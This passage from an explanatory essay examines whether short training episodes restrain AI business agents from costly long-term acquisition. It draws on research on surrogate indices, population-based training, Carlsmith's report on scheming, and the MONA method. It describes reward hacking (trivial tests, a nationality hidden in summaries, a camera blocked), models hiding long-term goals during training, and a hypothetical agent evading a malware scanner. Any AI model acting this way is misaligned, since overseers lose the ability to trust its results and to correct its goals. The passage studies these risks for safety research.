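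The predictions need not be accurate for this to work. Yang and colleagues show that a targeting rule performs just as well with inaccurate predictions as long as they rank the available actions correctly. In the three-period example, any credit above 76.7 for a remaining customer makes buying worthwhile, so credits of 80 and 240 lead to the same purchase. The size of the credit matters more when each additional customer costs more than the last, because it then determines how many the agent buys.

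Even so, predictions often lead to the wrong decision. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared decisions based on predictions from two weeks of data with decisions based on two-month tests, using 200 A/B tests at Netflix. Of the changes that the index would have approved, 79% also passed the two-month test. The index would have approved only 65% of the changes that passed that test.

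Some companies use a much cruder method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a measure as the short-run effect, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. With a factor of 10, the 12 that a customer pays in the first period would count as 120, and an agent looking one period ahead would pay 100 for that customer. It would also pay 100 for a customer who stays with probability 0.85 and is worth only 80.

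More elaborate predictions can fail too. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden differences between people can make a surrogate index overestimate long-term effects. In the worst case, a change can increase short-term engagement but reduce long-term retention.

Suppose past customers who logged in daily were worth 200 each and the rest were worth 50, because people who liked the product both logged in often and stayed. An agent rewarded on predicted value could offer small gifts for logging in. Each customer who started logging in daily would add 150 to its reward, even if the gifts had no effect on how long people stayed. An analyst who uses the index to judge a few proposed changes may never encounter this problem, but an agent that tries thousands of actions probably will. Such a reward can make an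 agent spend more on customers than a real long horizon would justify.

### Businesses that carry over

An agent that runs a real shop in one-month episodes carries customer gains and losses from each month into the next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this kind of carry-over could make an agent invest even when it was trained only on immediate reward (γ = 0). In each round of the game, the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before.

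| | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round, so it is a small investment. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, and agents with ordinary training almost always did, so carry-over alone was not enough to make them cooperate.

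The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 a round and one that always defects gets −0.5, so the copying favours agents that cooperate. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's γ was still 0.

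Companies could create the same effect by keeping their most successful agents. Suppose each agent learns only from the current month's profit, and the company periodically copies whichever agent made more in the latest month. One agent buys a customer every month at a cost of 100, and another buys none. In the third month, the buyer's profit is 66 lower than the other agent's. In the twelfth, it is 10 higher, because the buyer still has about nine customers, each paying 12 a month. A company that chooses after three months copies the agent that doesn't invest, and a company that chooses after a year copies the buyer. The reward window is one month in both cases, so the time between selections determines which behaviour survives.

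Krueger and colleagues also found this effect without copying when they used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it usually recorded the reward for cooperating after an earlier cooperation (0) and the reward for defecting after an earlier defection (−0.5). Cooperating could then look as good as defecting, even though the immediate reward for defecting is always 0.5 higher.

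As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent received the benefit of its investment. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the game. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed its users' interests and drove some types of user away faster. Rotating agents between shops might therefore reduce the incentive to invest, but a company couldn't rely on it.

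Resetting the business may not be enough either if the agent keeps its notes. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues treat memory as a property of the whole system that can last across tasks and sessions. An agent with this kind of memory could compare suppliers in the last days of one episode and use the results in the next.

### Goals that outlast the episode

Even if results after an episode don't affect training, the agent may learn a goal with a longer horizon than its reward. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses "episode" for the period over which training directly pressures a model to perform well. Carlsmith warns that a model trained this way might want reward only within the episode, or something else that happened to earn reward, rather than reward over all time. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins could learn to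 seek anything gold if it had seen no other gold objects.

An agent could similarly learn the wrong goal by pursuing profit with no end date. If nothing it can buy in training would pay off after the episode ends, training gives no reason to expect a goal limited to the episode. A goal with no end date may also be simpler to learn, though that is speculative.

The main argument against expecting the agent to learn the broader goal is that this goal lowers its reward whenever late investments are available. Buying the customer with three periods left reduces expected profit by 65.8, so training should discourage it. Carlsmith describes trainers doing this deliberately, by showing the model many situations where the intended goal and other possible goals lead to different actions.

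How well this works depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, the degree to which training tolerates less than the maximum reward. If a typical episode earns 10,000, one such purchase lowers the total by less than 0.7%. Training might not correct so small a loss, especially if profits vary widely between episodes for other reasons.

The correction could also fail completely if the model understands that it is in training. A model with a goal that extends beyond the episode could turn down late investments to score well, keep its goal, and act on it after deployment. Carlsmith calls this scheming, and it also requires the model to expect that scoring well now will bring more power later. The model's restraint in training would itself be an investment, but its trainers could mistake it for a sign of a short horizon. Carlsmith considers the likelihood of scheming an empirical question, but notes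 that evidence is hard to collect because a schemer would try to hide.

An agent can also get a long-term goal simply from its instructions. Carlsmith mentions that users' requests may largely determine the goals of agents built from language models. A company could train a model on tasks that last an hour and then ask it to maximise a bank balance over a year, which is the task in Vending-Bench 2.

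### Skills learned on shorter tasks

A one-year instruction has little effect if the model can't plan that far ahead. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, found that training on shorter tasks can improve long-range planning. They generated 3,300 environments from mathematical planning problems and trained a Qwen model with a single reward at the end of each episode. A score of 0 means the model did no better than a fixed default plan, and 1 means it matched the best possible result with full information.

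In one task, the model had to share a budget of 29 units across seven periods. Before training, it looked for the best choice in each period separately, spent 27 units in the first three and scored 0. After training, it planned all seven periods together and scored 1.

Shen and colleagues chose this pair of runs as an illustration, but their averages show the same pattern. Across five types of problem, the mean score rose from 0.20 to 0.82. On one type, training helped more when the task was longer and more complex.

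| Size of task | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 items over 5 periods | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 11 items over 11 periods | 0.09 | 0.95 |

The untrained model could already do the mathematics. It scored 0.96 when given each problem in writing and asked only for an answer, but 0.23 when it had the same information and had to carry out the plan step by step.

Both versions of the model in the budget example faced the same seven-period task, so the example isn't evidence that a longer horizon causes more acquisition. Training improved how well the model used its horizon without changing the horizon's length. The trained model also spent less at the start, because the budget had to last and early spending bought nothing that would grow. If it had been able to buy customers, better planning might have led it to spend more at the start.

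The skill carried over to a much longer business. The generated environments averaged about 60 turns, but the trained model also did well on E-Commerce Bench, the simulated year of running online stores, where its runs took 1,147 to 1,825 turns. Its final balance averaged 182,844, compared with 54,294 before training, and it completed all five runs, while the untrained model went bankrupt in one. These results show that training on short tasks need not limit a model to short-term business, although final balances don't measure how much the model invested. Several of the researchers had also worked on E-Commerce Bench, so a test by an independent group would be useful.

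### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Some researchers want an agent that follows long plans but has no incentive to invent them by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for this called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA uses only the reward for the current step, which has two parts:

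reward for the step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is a score for how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The overseer can be a person, another model or a fixed rule, but must judge the action without seeing its results. The agent can therefore learn a long plan only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not its later situations or rewards.

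A MONA agent would spend 100 on advertising to win the customer if the overseer's approval, plus any payment from the customer in the same step, exceeded 100. It would sell at a loss of 30 a period to drive out a rival only if the overseer's approval each period exceeded 30. A trainer can't encourage the first investment and discourage the second by adjusting γ, but an overseer could approve the advertising and reject the attempt to drive out the rival.

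Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings where an early action could make later rewards easier to obtain in a way the designers didn't want.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote tests that were too easy, followed by poor programs | Scored lower in training but wrote better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decided about as well as possible without the nationality |
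| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks | Pushed in one block |

The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. In the loan task, the researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became much worse when the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, which showed that it was using the hidden information.

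These experiments isolate the effect of the horizon well, because both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in how many later rewards affected each action. The camera task comes closest to acquisition. Each move reduced the reward by 0.01, each block earned 1, and the episode normally ended when the camera saw a block fall in. Moving a block in front of the camera reduced the reward slightly at first but allowed the agent to collect a second block's reward. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to do this. However, blocking the camera gave the agent control over its own supervision, and the experiments don't show whether a short horizon would also make an agent less likely to buy customers or equipment.

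The overseer's judgement mattered too. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the camera task, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. In the loan task, when they based approval on the outcome of a decision made by a fixed copy of the model, the agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary. A customer's predicted lifetime value could cause the same problem if the trainer calculates it from what the customer does after the agent acts, because the agent could then gain by influencing that behaviour.

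Farquhar and colleagues expect an agent trained with MONA to earn less reward than one trained the ordinary way, almost by definition, because it won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Their example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent running a business might similarly pass up an unusual but profitable investment. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

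They expect monitoring to become less reliable as agents improve, and illustrate this with an agent trained to make a profit using a computer. Suppose it discovers that it can earn money by emailing ransomware, and a scanner detects the malicious code. If the trainer penalises the agent for each detection, ordinary reinforcement learning could teach it to compress the code so the scanner misses it. An agent trained with MONA would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

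The method does not prevent harm that takes only one step. If a step is a single email, an agent could still sign an exclusive contract with the only wholesaler in town, provided the overseer failed to see the danger. If a step is a month of trading, the agent could gain control of a rival's supplies and use that control within the same step. The agent also has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are. And MONA only avoids rewarding long-term schemes, so a model that had developed a long-term goal elsewhere could still pursue it.

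### When a short episode restrains acquisition

A short episode discourages costly acquisitions only if the agent gets no credit for what happens after it ends. The table shows how acquiring the customer who costs 100 affects the agent's expected return when three periods remain.

| Training arrangement | Expected gain from buying |
|---|---|
| Cash profit only, followed by a full reset | −65.8 |
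| Value estimate continues past the limit, γ = 0.99 | +99.7 |
| Credit of 240 for each remaining customer | +140 |
| MONA, with no approval for the purchase | −88 |
| MONA, with approval worth 150 | +62 |

In the two MONA rows, the customer's first payment of 12 arrives in the same step as the purchase. The agent in the first row is restrained only while the business resets, the company doesn't select agents based on later results, and the agent hasn't learned a broader goal. Even then, it has no reason to refuse leverage that costs nothing, and it has strong reason to exploit its customers before the close.

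The restraint may also disappear after training, because a real business doesn't reset. Suppose an agent learned from 12-period episodes, without discounting, and always knew how many periods were left. In training, it would buy the customer only in the first two periods, when at least 11 remained. In a real shop, it would buy in every period if the owner always told it that 12 periods remained, and would never buy if the owner always told it that three remained.

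A trainer can check for a hidden long horizon by offering the agent, in the last period of an episode, a purchase that pays off only after the episode ends. If the agent buys even though it knows the business will reset, either its horizon is longer than the episode or it has misunderstood the offer. If it refuses, the trainer learns less, because a model that recognises the test could refuse and still invest for the long run once it runs a real business.
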